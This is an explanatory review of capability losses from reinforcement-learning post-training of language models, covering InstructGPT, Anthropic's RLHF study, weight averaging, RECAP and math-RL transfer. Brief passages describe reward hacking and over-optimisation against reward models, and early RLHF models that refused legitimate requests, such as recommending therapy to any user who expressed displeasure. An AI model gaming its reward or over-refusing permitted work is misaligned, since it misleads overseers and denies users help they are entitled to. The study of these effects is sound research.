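# The capability tax of reinforcement-learning post-training on language models, and whether distillation avoids it

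## What is a capability tax, and which training methods are at issue?

A capability tax is a loss of ability that post-training causes in a language model. Post-training is all the training after the model has learned to predict text. Developers use it to make the model answer questions, refuse dangerous requests or work through mathematics problems. A growing share of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program or a second model grades them, and the training makes answers with high grades more likely.

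Reinforcement learning often improves a model at the task it targets, but the losses are harder to notice than the gains. A model that has improved at mathematics may have become worse at translation or more confident in its wrong answers. It may also be weaker at mathematics than it could have been, because its developers added a second goal to the grading. Researchers call all of these losses taxes, although showing that one occurs doesn't show that the others do. Some hope to get the same gains with smaller losses through distillation, in which a model learns to match the outputs of another model or of a better-informed copy of itself.

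### From predicting text to imitating answers

A language model takes in a stretch of text and puts out a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

P(x) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6 at the start of an answer, and a full stop a probability of 0.5 after it, the answer "Paris." has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Software produces text by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer on one try and a wrong one on the next. Training changes the probabilities, and so how often each answer appears.

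In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters at each position to make the token that came next more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the loss they minimise as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that token. The loss is 0.11 when the probability was 0.9, and 4.6 when it was 0.01. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions about capitals.

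Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) fixes that by training with the same loss on different text. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers, from people or from a stronger model, and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. This stage used about a million examples for Tülu 3, an open model with a fully published training recipe.

### Learning from grades

SFT needs somebody to write the answer. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to grade one. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe it as a loop: take a prompt, sample responses from the model, give each response a number (the reward), adjust the parameters so that higher-reward responses become more likely, and start again. The usual objective is

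maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an answer written by the model π, r the reward, and E the average over many prompts and answers. The second term holds the model near π₀, the starting model, which has usually been through SFT already. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another; here it is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from π. The number β sets the price of moving away. Some training runs set it to zero and do without the penalty. Clay and colleagues give two reasons for having one: it guards against reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well without doing the task, and it protects the model's fluency.

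To see the effect of β, suppose the starting model gets a certain question right 20% of the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training could raise the rate to 90%. The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old would then be 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. (Swapping the two distributions would give 1.36, so the order matters.) At β = 0.1, the changed model scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 1.15 = 0.79, which is better than the unchanged model's 0.2. At β = 1, it scores −0.25, which is worse. Lambert derives the best policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e raised to the power r/β, where r is the reward, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. At β = 1, the multiplication takes right answers from 0.2 to 0.54 and leaves wrong ones at 0.8, so after rescaling the model is right 40% of the time.

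Because this kind of training multiplies an answer's existing probability, an answer that starts at zero stays at zero. This is why Clay and colleagues describe it as moving probability around inside the distribution that pretraining left behind. They tested this by training models to produce one exact film quotation, with a reward only for the full string. Qwen2-7B, which produced the line about 3.5% of the time beforehand, learned it after some 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. The two models also differ in size and generation, but the result held when the researchers changed the starting probability directly. Models first fine-tuned on the line learned it quickly, and models trained to avoid it failed. The limit applies to all-or-nothing rewards. They report that with partial credit for near misses, reinforcement learning can teach behaviour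 that the starting model almost never shows.

The reward can come from people or from a program. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the common Bradley–Terry form, a one-point lead means a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The score is only an estimate of what people like, so with enough training the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates, such as unhelpful answers that are long and sound confident. Lambert considers some of this over-optimisation unavoidable.

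In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final number with the known solution, or runs its code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. This reward is much harder to game, but it is also narrow. When the model gets a sum right, the reward doesn't measure how sure it was or whether it can still translate French. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million preference pairs after SFT, then applied RLVR to only about ten thousand prompts.

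GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for RLVR, grades each answer against other answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the first answer an "advantage" of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The update then makes every token of the first answer more likely and every token of the other three less likely, with a cap on how much a single step may change. If two of the four answers had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a correct answer gets a larger advantage when it is the only one. One variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division for this reason. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model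 learns nothing from the question.

Reinforcement learning is on-policy because the model trains on text it wrote itself, whereas SFT is off-policy because its answers come from another source. In practice, the copy of the model that writes the answers is often a few updates behind the copy being trained, so most reinforcement learning on language models is slightly off-policy too.

### Learning from a teacher

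Distillation replaces the grader with a teacher model. In the older, off-policy form, the teacher writes the text, and the student learns to reproduce it or to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Its weakness, Lambert explains, is that the student trains on the teacher's text but must later continue its own, where one early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything it trained on. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gave it 0.1, the token's score is ln 0.5 − ln 0.1 ≈ +1.6. If the probabilities are swapped, the score is −1.6. A thousand-token answer therefore receives a thousand scores, whereas RLVR gives it one. The teacher need not be a bigger model. In self-distillation, it is an earlier or separately trained copy of the same model, or the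 same model with privileged context, which is information such as a worked solution that the teacher sees in training and the student never sees.

### What a model can lose

Forgetting is the most obvious loss. After training on one task, the model scores lower on tasks outside that training. Researchers measure this by comparing its scores before and after on unrelated tests, such as general knowledge, translation or programming. A lower score doesn't always mean a lost ability, though. Lambert warns that the prompt format alone can drop a model's score from 60% to almost zero, and a model that has learned a new way of laying out its answers may fail a test whose grading software expects the old one.

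Other losses, such as poorer calibration, can go unnoticed while the score on the trained task rises. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence should be correct. The model may state its confidence after its answer, or researchers may calculate it from the token probabilities. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers does not take calibration into account.

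Expected calibration error (ECE) is one of two calibration measures that recur in the literature. It groups answers by similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. For example, if six of ten answers at 90% confidence are right, the gap is 0.30. If five of another ten answers at 60% confidence are right, the gap is 0.10, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.20.

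The Brier score is the average, over all answers, of the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For the first ten answers, each of the six right ones contributes (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each of the four wrong ones contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is 0.33. Lower is better for both measures.

ECE and the Brier score can disagree. If the model had reported 60% confidence in all ten of those answers, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence wouldn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would still be 0.24, because that score reaches zero only when the model gives full confidence to every right answer and none to any wrong one. Both measures also depend on accuracy. A model that always reports 90% confidence looks badly overconfident at 60% accuracy and perfectly calibrated at 90%, even though it reports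 confidence the same way. A drop in ECE during training may therefore mean only that the model got better at the task.

A model's score can also rise while the range of problems it can solve narrows. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, pass@1 is 10% and pass@10 is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Researchers usually estimate pass@k from a batch of samples. If one of four sampled answers is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%.

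Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 10% of its attempts. Its average pass@1 is 10%, and its average pass@50 is above 99%. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first problem on 90% of its attempts and never solves the second. Average pass@1 has risen to 45%, a large improvement for anyone who asks once, but average pass@50 has fallen to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

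The remaining loss is on the trained task itself and comes from training for two goals at once. Developers may want a model that solves science problems and also states its confidence honestly, or one that writes good code and also refuses to write malware. A model rewarded for both goals may end up less accurate than one rewarded for accuracy alone, even if it is far more accurate than it was before training. Whether that counts as a loss depends on whether the baseline is the model before training or the one rewarded only for accuracy.

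### Two baselines

Suppose a model scores 40% on a mathematics test. Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics raises its score to 70%. A second run, identical except that it also rewards calibrated confidence, raises the score from 40% to 60%. The second run shows a gain of 20 points over the starting model but a tax of 10 points relative to ordinary training. Both figures are correct, and a paper that reports only one can make the method look either harmless or damaging to capability.

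The first baseline, the starting model, is useful to someone who already runs that model and is deciding whether to replace it, while the second is useful to a developer who has decided to train anyway and is choosing a reward. Forgetting can only be measured against the starting model, because it means losing an ability that model had. The starting model never had the 10 points in the example, so a method for preserving old abilities would not recover them, though a different way of teaching calibration might gain them.

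Many papers use "base" for the model their experiment started from, even when the company that released it had already trained it with SFT and reinforcement learning. A capability loss measured against such a model is weak evidence of what a true base model would have lost.

### Where the words come from

The older phrase is "alignment tax", where alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. Wiktionary traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent. In general use, the phrase covers any extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one. In an Alignment Forum entry, markovial and Dakara note that "tax" can mislead, since the cost may be developers' time, computing power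 or performance as well as money.

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, brought the idea into experiments on language models. They called a model aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless, and described the worry that "aligned models may be weaker than raw or unaligned models". Their heading for the topic, "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses", covered both losses and gains in capability. In their tests, a prompt that set out good behaviour made small models somewhat worse at coding and helped large ones.

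Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided the idea into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post published by January 2023. A performance tax is a drop in some capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one fit to release. Leike roughly guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback, had added 5 to 20% to the development cost of GPT-3, the model it was built on. Getting from a pretrained model to a releasable one had taken about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of the post OpenAI could produce a fairly good model in three.

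Leike also proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing power a model needs, when it answers, to get back to its old score. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (Leike's post also gives a tax of 40% for a model that must write four answers on a tenth of all tasks, but the extra computing is 30%, because the model would have written the first answer anyway.) Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers can easily switch to a rival. Using ten times the computing power could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, since they have no customers to lose.

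In these terms, a capability tax is a performance tax, and a method that avoids it may still incur the other two. For example, distillation from a specialised teacher requires training the teacher first.

The term "capability tax" appears in *The Illusion of Certainty*, a Salesforce paper by Zhang, Peng and colleagues (April 2026). They use it for the accuracy a model gives up when its reward also penalises bad calibration, and they cite Askell and colleagues for the idea. The citation fits because Askell and colleagues had listed calibration as a part of honesty. Askell and colleagues compared a model with and without its alignment prompt, and Leike compared an aligned model with the pretrained one, but Zhang and colleagues compare two trained models. In their science test, Qwen3-8B began at 31.0%, reached 74.5% with ordinary GRPO, and reached 65.8% with a calibration term in the reward.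 The calibrated model therefore gained 34.8 points over the starting model, but its tax was 8.7 points relative to ordinary GRPO.

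## What did training on human feedback cost early models?

Researchers began measuring the tax in detail in 2022, on models trained with RLHF. Their results are dated, because newer models have replaced GPT-3 and its contemporaries and the training recipes have changed. But later researchers have used the same tests and remedies, and they still disagree about whether the tax affects large models at all.

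### What InstructGPT lost

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT, then ranked the models' answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. The researchers then trained the models on about 31,000 customer prompts with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm that GRPO is based on.

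The contractors preferred the 175B InstructGPT's answers to those of the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time, and they even preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT's answers to the 175B GPT-3's. But PPO lowered the models' scores on several public tests, including two of reading comprehension (SQuADv2 and DROP), one of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and one of French-to-English translation. The table gives the scores of the 175B models, with and without solved examples in the prompt.

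| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, no examples | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, no examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translation, no examples | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Translation, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
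| HellaSwag, no examples | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| HellaSwag, with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

With examples in the prompt, the PPO model scored about 18 points lower than GPT-3, a true base model, on SQuADv2 and about 13 points lower on translation. Some of the loss came before reinforcement learning. On DROP without examples, the SFT model scored nearly 12 points below GPT-3, and the PPO model scored less than 3 points below the SFT model. (The split is approximate, because PPO started from a slightly different SFT model than the one in the table.) With examples, the SFT model scored no lower than GPT-3 on DROP, so it could still do the task when the prompt showed what an answer should look like.

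The scoring may explain part of this. The reading tests use F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. If the reference is "25 to 44" and the model writes "people aged 25 to 44", only three of the model's five words match, so a simple F1 calculation gives this correct answer 75 out of 100. A model that has learned to write helpful full sentences can therefore lose points without getting worse at reading.

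PPO also raised some scores. With examples in the prompt, the 175B model's score on RTE, which tests whether a passage supports a conclusion, rose from 61% to 71%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75%.

### Mixing pretraining text back in

To recover the lost ability, Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective:

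maximise E[r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] + γ · E[ln π(z)]

The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty. In the new term, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, so the term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed. At each step the researchers computed one update from graded answers and another from pretraining passages, multiplied the second by γ = 27.8, and added the two. The model therefore kept training on text prediction while it learned to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

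They used eight pretraining passages for every graded answer, which doubled the training time. With four, the model often got worse at predicting pretraining text during training. People gave better ratings to models from preliminary runs with 32, but those runs took several times as long.

With examples in the prompt, the mix recovered all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. Without examples, it recovered only about 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP, even though DROP was one of the two tests the researchers had used to choose γ. The contractors' preferences hardly changed.

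Strengthening the KL penalty, a simpler remedy, sharply lowered the reward and didn't fully restore the reading scores. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3B model by raising β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, and measuring the distance from GPT-3 itself. A likely reason for the result is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts, which were mostly customers' instructions in English. It doesn't directly protect the model's handling of French, whereas pretraining text contains some French.

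### Did larger models lose less?

A month later, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported nearly the opposite result. The Anthropic researchers trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on people's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, without InstructGPT's supervised stage or its pretraining mix. They compared each model's accuracy before and after this training on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion. The small models lost accuracy, and the researchers called these alignment taxes "severe". The 13B and 52B models gained accuracy on every test except TriviaQA when the prompt contained no examples, and stayed level when it did. Askell and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when they used only a prompt to make models behave well.

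In models already fine-tuned on Python code, RLHF also lowered the programming scores of small models and raised those of large ones, although the human feedback contained almost no programming. After RLHF, the 52B model beat its starting model on pass@k at every k tested, up to 100. The gains were modest, and putting a few examples of good code in the starting model's prompt improved its scores slightly more than RLHF did.

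To explain the effect of size, Bai and colleagues cited earlier findings that larger models forget less when fine-tuned. They also noted that their own experiment may have favoured large models in two ways. They had collected the feedback from conversations with 52B models, so the training text resembled what those models would write. They had also listed the answer options in the prompt for multiple-choice questions, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones.

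InstructGPT's scores don't fit the explanation that larger models avoid these losses. Without the pretraining mix, and with examples in the prompt, the 175B model lost more than either smaller model on all four tests in the table above. On SQuADv2 it lost 17.8 points, against 10.8 for the 1.3B model and 10.0 for the 6B model. It also lost more as a proportion of its original score. The choice of tests can't explain the whole disagreement either, because HellaSwag scores moved in opposite directions in the two studies. The teams also differed in their training stages, feedback data and the way they posed the questions, and neither varied these one at a time. Bai and colleagues' large models are evidence that RLHF can cause almost no loss at 52 billion parameters, but the 175B InstructGPT shows that size alone doesn't guarantee this.

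OpenAI's next comparison, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), found no drop in average exam scores after RLHF. On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed much more. The score on the quantitative part of the Graduate Record Examination rose from 57.5% to 67.5%, while the SAT mathematics score fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. Some of this is probably noise, since the quantitative scores are consistent with a 40-question paper, on which ten percentage points would be four answers.

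The exam result is good evidence against a large general loss of knowledge. It is weak evidence about the abilities that InstructGPT lost, because answering multiple-choice questions is a different task from translating a sentence or extracting an answer from a passage. OpenAI left out the free-response questions because its way of sampling answers probably favoured the model trained to follow instructions. GPT-4's calibration did get worse, which an average exam score doesn't measure.

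### Averaging the weights before and after

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is the most systematic comparison of remedies from this period. The researchers worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose pretraining data is public. They first applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, then trained the model on Bai and colleagues' preference data. Their main method was rejection sampling. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. They measured the tax relative to the model after SFT, so their results exclude any abilities lost during SFT.

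As the reward rose over ten rounds, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined. Lin and colleagues published these results as curves, and the scales of the plots indicate that translation was affected by far the most. As reward goes from about 5 to 7, the scale for translation runs from 5 to 30 points of BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The scale for reading comprehension covers 11 to 17 points of F1, and the scale for common sense covers only about one percentage point.

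The researchers then tried to keep the reward while losing less. They stopped training early, penalised changes to the model's weights (its parameters), restricted training to a small set of added weights, and penalised differences between the new model's outputs and the old one's. Each of these reduced the tax, and each also reduced the reward. The best trade-off nearly everywhere came from a simpler method, which they applied after training had finished:

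new weights = (1 − α) · weights before RLHF + α · weights after RLHF

If a weight was 0.30 before and 0.50 after, an equal average sets it to 0.40. The method needs no further training, so a developer can try many values of α and keep the one that works best. Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2, which reduced the tax in their tests without lowering the reward. (By the formula, that would give the RLHF weights a share of only 20%. The rewards they plot for such low ratios are close to those of the full RLHF model, so 0.2 is more likely the share of the earlier weights.)

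Averaging also beat a stronger KL penalty, and it beat replaying pretraining text on two of the three groups of tests. Replay won only on reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues suggest that replay covers too little of what a model knows. They replayed up to four times as much text as they used for RLHF, or 1.6 billion tokens, but OpenLLaMA had trained on 1.2 trillion. That is about 0.13% of the total. (They give 0.03%, which is the share for 400 million tokens.)

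Surprisingly, averaging two sets of weights can produce a good model. Lin and colleagues explain this with a simplified classifier that relies on n features of its input, each of which fails with probability p. Its accuracy is an increasing function of (1 − p)√n. If two such classifiers handle similar tasks and share nₒ features, the accuracy of their average is the same function of (1 − p) · √2 · n/√(n + nₒ). With n = 8 and p = 0.25, this quantity is 2.1 for each classifier alone. For their average, it is 3.0 if they share no features and 2.1 if they share all eight. Averaging classifiers with different features helps because those features are less likely to fail together, but there is no gain if the tasks have nothing in common.

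A language model has many layers and writes text, so this derivation is an analogy for RLHF, not a proof about it. It leads to the prediction that averaging should help most in the layers nearest the input, because they handle basics such as word meanings, which are useful both for translating and for scoring well on a reward model. The researchers tested this by dividing OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaging one block at a time. Averaging only layers 1 to 8 improved both the reading score and the reward. The effect also appeared in models trained with PPO and with DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

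This led them to give each block its own ratio. Their method, Heterogeneous Model Averaging, fixes the mean of the three ratios and searches for the combination that best preserves the reward. To avoid another round of reinforcement learning, it collects about 2,000 high-reward answers from the RLHF model and chooses the ratios that make those answers most likely, using that likelihood as a stand-in for the reward. This gave a better trade-off than a single ratio. Dividing the model into six or nine blocks raised the reward further but lowered the reading scores, apparently because the extra freedom let the search overfit the reward.

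The researchers repeated the test on Zephyr-7B-β, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO. Block-by-block averaging raised its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own, rose from 8.1% to 9.3%. That is a difference of about ten answers on the benchmark's 805 prompts and could be chance. The safer conclusion is that averaging recovered some ability with no visible loss of helpfulness. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove the tax entirely.

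### Can the tax be negative?

Some of these results suggest that the benefits of alignment make up for any loss of capability. A base model may contain a great deal of knowledge, but people find it hard to use. If RLHF makes the model do what people ask, it becomes more useful to them, which gives developers a commercial reason to align it. Bai and colleagues concluded that there is little reason to deploy a model without this training.

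Contractors preferred the 1.3B version of InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 about 135 times its size. Jan Leike proposed measuring the tax in extra computing power, and by that measure it was heavily negative. The final training run for the 175B InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3.

How much of this is a gain in ability depends on the comparison. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with well-chosen examples, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85% to 71%. Bai and colleagues' programming models also gained about as much from a good prompt as from RLHF. Part of the improvement is therefore easier access to abilities the base model already had, which helps someone who types a plain question more than an engineer who would have written a good prompt anyway. Preferences also depend on what people ask for. More than half of the InstructGPT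 prompts called for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and a customer who needed translations could have been better off with GPT-3.

Training on human feedback also made some early models refuse too often, a problem that neither exam scores nor average preferences capture well. Some of Bai and colleagues' early models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Refusing is easy to learn and scores well for harmlessness. The feedback made this worse because contractors had marked the more harmful of two replies, which taught the models what to avoid but not how to answer a difficult request well. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. A multiple-choice test can miss excessive refusal, since a model may pick the right answer about a drug interaction and still refuse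 to discuss it with a nurse.

InstructGPT's low tax doesn't include refusals of legitimate requests, because Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness during training and left refusals for later work. Their model would give advice on shoplifting. For a developer who wants a model to refuse such requests, the relevant tax is the number of legitimate requests it also refuses. The same problem returns when developers add safety training to reasoning models.

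Training on human feedback can also increase the computing power a model uses per answer, even as its preference score rises. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and every extra token takes computing power. The researchers suspected that they had caused this by telling contractors to reward humility.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, compares the base and post-trained versions of Ministral 3 14B and of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Human graders gave the base models 2.5% and 2.7% of the available marks, far below the post-trained versions. The base models responded to every question but rarely supplied the analysis it asked for. These results support the view that post-training makes large models much more useful. They are weak evidence on whether the models lose anything, because the prompts and length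 limits differed between the two groups, and the comparison covers all of post-training rather than RLHF alone. A base model that fails to produce an analysis on request may still translate better than its post-trained successor, as GPT-3 did.

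## Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks damage other abilities?

InstructGPT and its contemporaries learned from people's preferences on a wide range of prompts. RLVR is usually narrower, since developers often run it on mathematics or code alone. This sometimes does more damage to other abilities, but several models have improved on tasks far from their training data, and some apparent losses come from how a test's scoring code extracts the model's answers.

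### Losses in vision-language models

One controlled experiment found a loss in a model that handles images as well as text. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, without a KL penalty, for 500 steps on problems in mathematics and in understanding charts and photographs. The model's score on LISA, which tests whether a model can find the part of an image that a sentence describes, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. Its performance on perception was already below the starting model's after about 100 steps.

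Scores on OCRBench v2, a test of reading text in images, fell by about a point. Scores rose on the other seven tests in the comparison, not all of which were about reasoning. For example, the score on VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about images, rose from 50.8 to 62.5.

Phan and colleagues also tested reasoning models that other teams had built from Qwen2.5-VL, and these generally did worse than their starting models on perception. OpenVLThinker-7B scored 42.7 on LISA and Vision-R1-7B scored 47.3. These results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning because such models often go through several kinds of training. Some scores may also reflect grading errors. Vision-R1-7B scored exactly zero on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams. Even guessing would get some answers right, so the grading software probably failed to find the model's answers. Phan and colleagues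 also list faithfulness among the damaged abilities but give no score for it.

One released model, MiMo-VL-7B-RL, stayed close to its starting point. Its developers had rewarded several abilities besides reasoning, and Phan and colleagues think that is why.

### Why a KL penalty may not protect other tasks

As the InstructGPT results suggested, a KL penalty restrains a model only on the prompts in the training batch. Suppose training on mathematics raises the chance of a right answer to a typical problem from 50% to 60%, but also changes weights that the model uses for images, so that its success at locating an object drops from 65% to 20%. The KL divergence on the mathematics problem is 0.02, so the penalty is tiny. The divergence on the image task is 0.43, but the penalty doesn't include it because the batch contains no such tasks.

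Phan and colleagues' remedy, RECAP (Replay-Enhanced Capability Preservation), puts general data into the training. Alongside the reasoning problems, the model practises drawing boxes around described objects and reading text in images. This creates several objectives at once, such as a correct answer, the right format and an accurate box. RECAP gives each one a weight that changes during training:

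priority = (earlier average loss ÷ recent average loss) + (spread of the loss ÷ sum of the two averages)

weight = K · e^(priority/T) ÷ (sum of e^(priority/T) over all K objectives)

Each average covers ten steps, and T is 5. The first term is large while an objective is still improving, and the second is large while it fluctuates. Models learn the format quickly, so its priority soon falls to about 1 + 0 = 1. Accuracy on reasoning problems keeps fluctuating, so its priority is about 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. With only these two objectives, the weights would be 0.97 for format and 1.03 for accuracy.

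The table shows some of the results for the 7B model.

| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | VizWiz | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.1 | 39.5 | 50.8 | 25.6 | 26.3 |
| Reasoning data only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 62.5 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| With general data, equal weights | 65.2 | 38.1 | 54.1 | 31.9 | 36.1 |
| With general data, equal weights and a KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 53.1 | 29.6 | 34.0 |
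| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 62.0 | 34.2 | 40.8 |

Adding general data with equal weights reversed the loss on LISA, but the model scored almost five points lower on MathVerse, which tests mathematics with diagrams, than it did after training on reasoning alone. RECAP kept both gains and scored above the starting model on all nine tests. It also shortened the model's reasoning on the training problems from about 67 words to 27. Adding a KL penalty lowered the reasoning scores without helping on LISA. Phan and colleagues tested the KL penalty only in combination with general data, so their experiment can't show whether a penalty alone would have prevented the original loss.

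There are two reasons to be cautious about RECAP. First, its weights differ by only about 6% late in training, as in the example, which is a small difference to produce a five-point gain on MathVerse, and the scores are reported without error bars. Second, the general data included a large set of exercises in locating described objects, which is nearly the skill that LISA tests. The result is good evidence that practising a skill preserves it, but a developer would still have to know in advance which skills to practise.

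### Mathematics training that helped elsewhere

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found gains in other abilities after training on mathematics. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model, on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, using a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty, and other copies with SFT on correct solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B.

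After reinforcement learning, the model's average rose from 27.7 to 53.8 on four mathematics tests and from 30 to 51 on four tests of science, programming, planning and medicine. (The paper prints the last average as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.) The model also improved on all four tests that need little reasoning, which covered conversation about a passage (CoQA), common sense about time (MC-TACO), following instructions (IFEval) and recognising made-up facts (HaluEval). Its average on these rose from 45.7 to 53.2. The copy trained by SFT on long solutions improved almost as much at mathematics, but its average on the tests that need little reasoning fell to 21.1.

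Some of the gain probably comes from training making it easier for the model to use what it already knew. The base model scored 10.7% on the multiple-choice planning test, where guessing should have done better, and 65.4% after training. Base models often fail to give their answers in the form a test expects, so any training that teaches them to finish with a clear answer will raise their scores.

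Format can also exaggerate losses. Huan and colleagues tested the released Qwen3-14B, which can answer either directly or after long written reasoning. On IFEval, it scored 90.5 when it answered directly and 42.9 when it reasoned first. On HaluEval, the scores were 70.7 and 5.5. The weights were the same, so forgetting can't explain the gaps. The low scores of the SFT copies may have a similar cause, because they were trained to imitate long reasoning. In one example, a user asked for a resignation email and told the model to repeat the request first, with no words before it. The model trained by reinforcement learning did so, but a model trained by SFT began by reasoning about the instructions and never produced the email.

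Huan and colleagues designed this controlled experiment after comparing more than 20 released models. In that comparison, they measured transfer by dividing the average relative change in scores on untrained tasks by the average relative change on mathematics tests. On tasks that need little reasoning, transfer was negative for every SFT model they list and positive for all but one of the models trained by reinforcement learning.

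This index can be misleading when the starting score is close to zero. For example, Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a published recipe called SimpleRL, has a transfer index of +76. Its CoQA score rose from 0.2 to 0.7, which counts as a gain of 250%. Its scores on two of the other three tests fell, and without CoQA the index would be negative. The controlled experiment is better evidence, since the absolute scores rose on every test that needs little reasoning.

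The 2026 conference version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* attributes the better transfer to on-policy training, whether the signal comes from rewards or supervised learning.

### Following instructions and declining to answer

Reinforcement learning on mathematics doesn't usually make models much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues give IFEval scores before and after training for seven models trained this way, including their own. Five improved by 0.8 to 5.9 points, and a 1.5B model lost 1.8 points.

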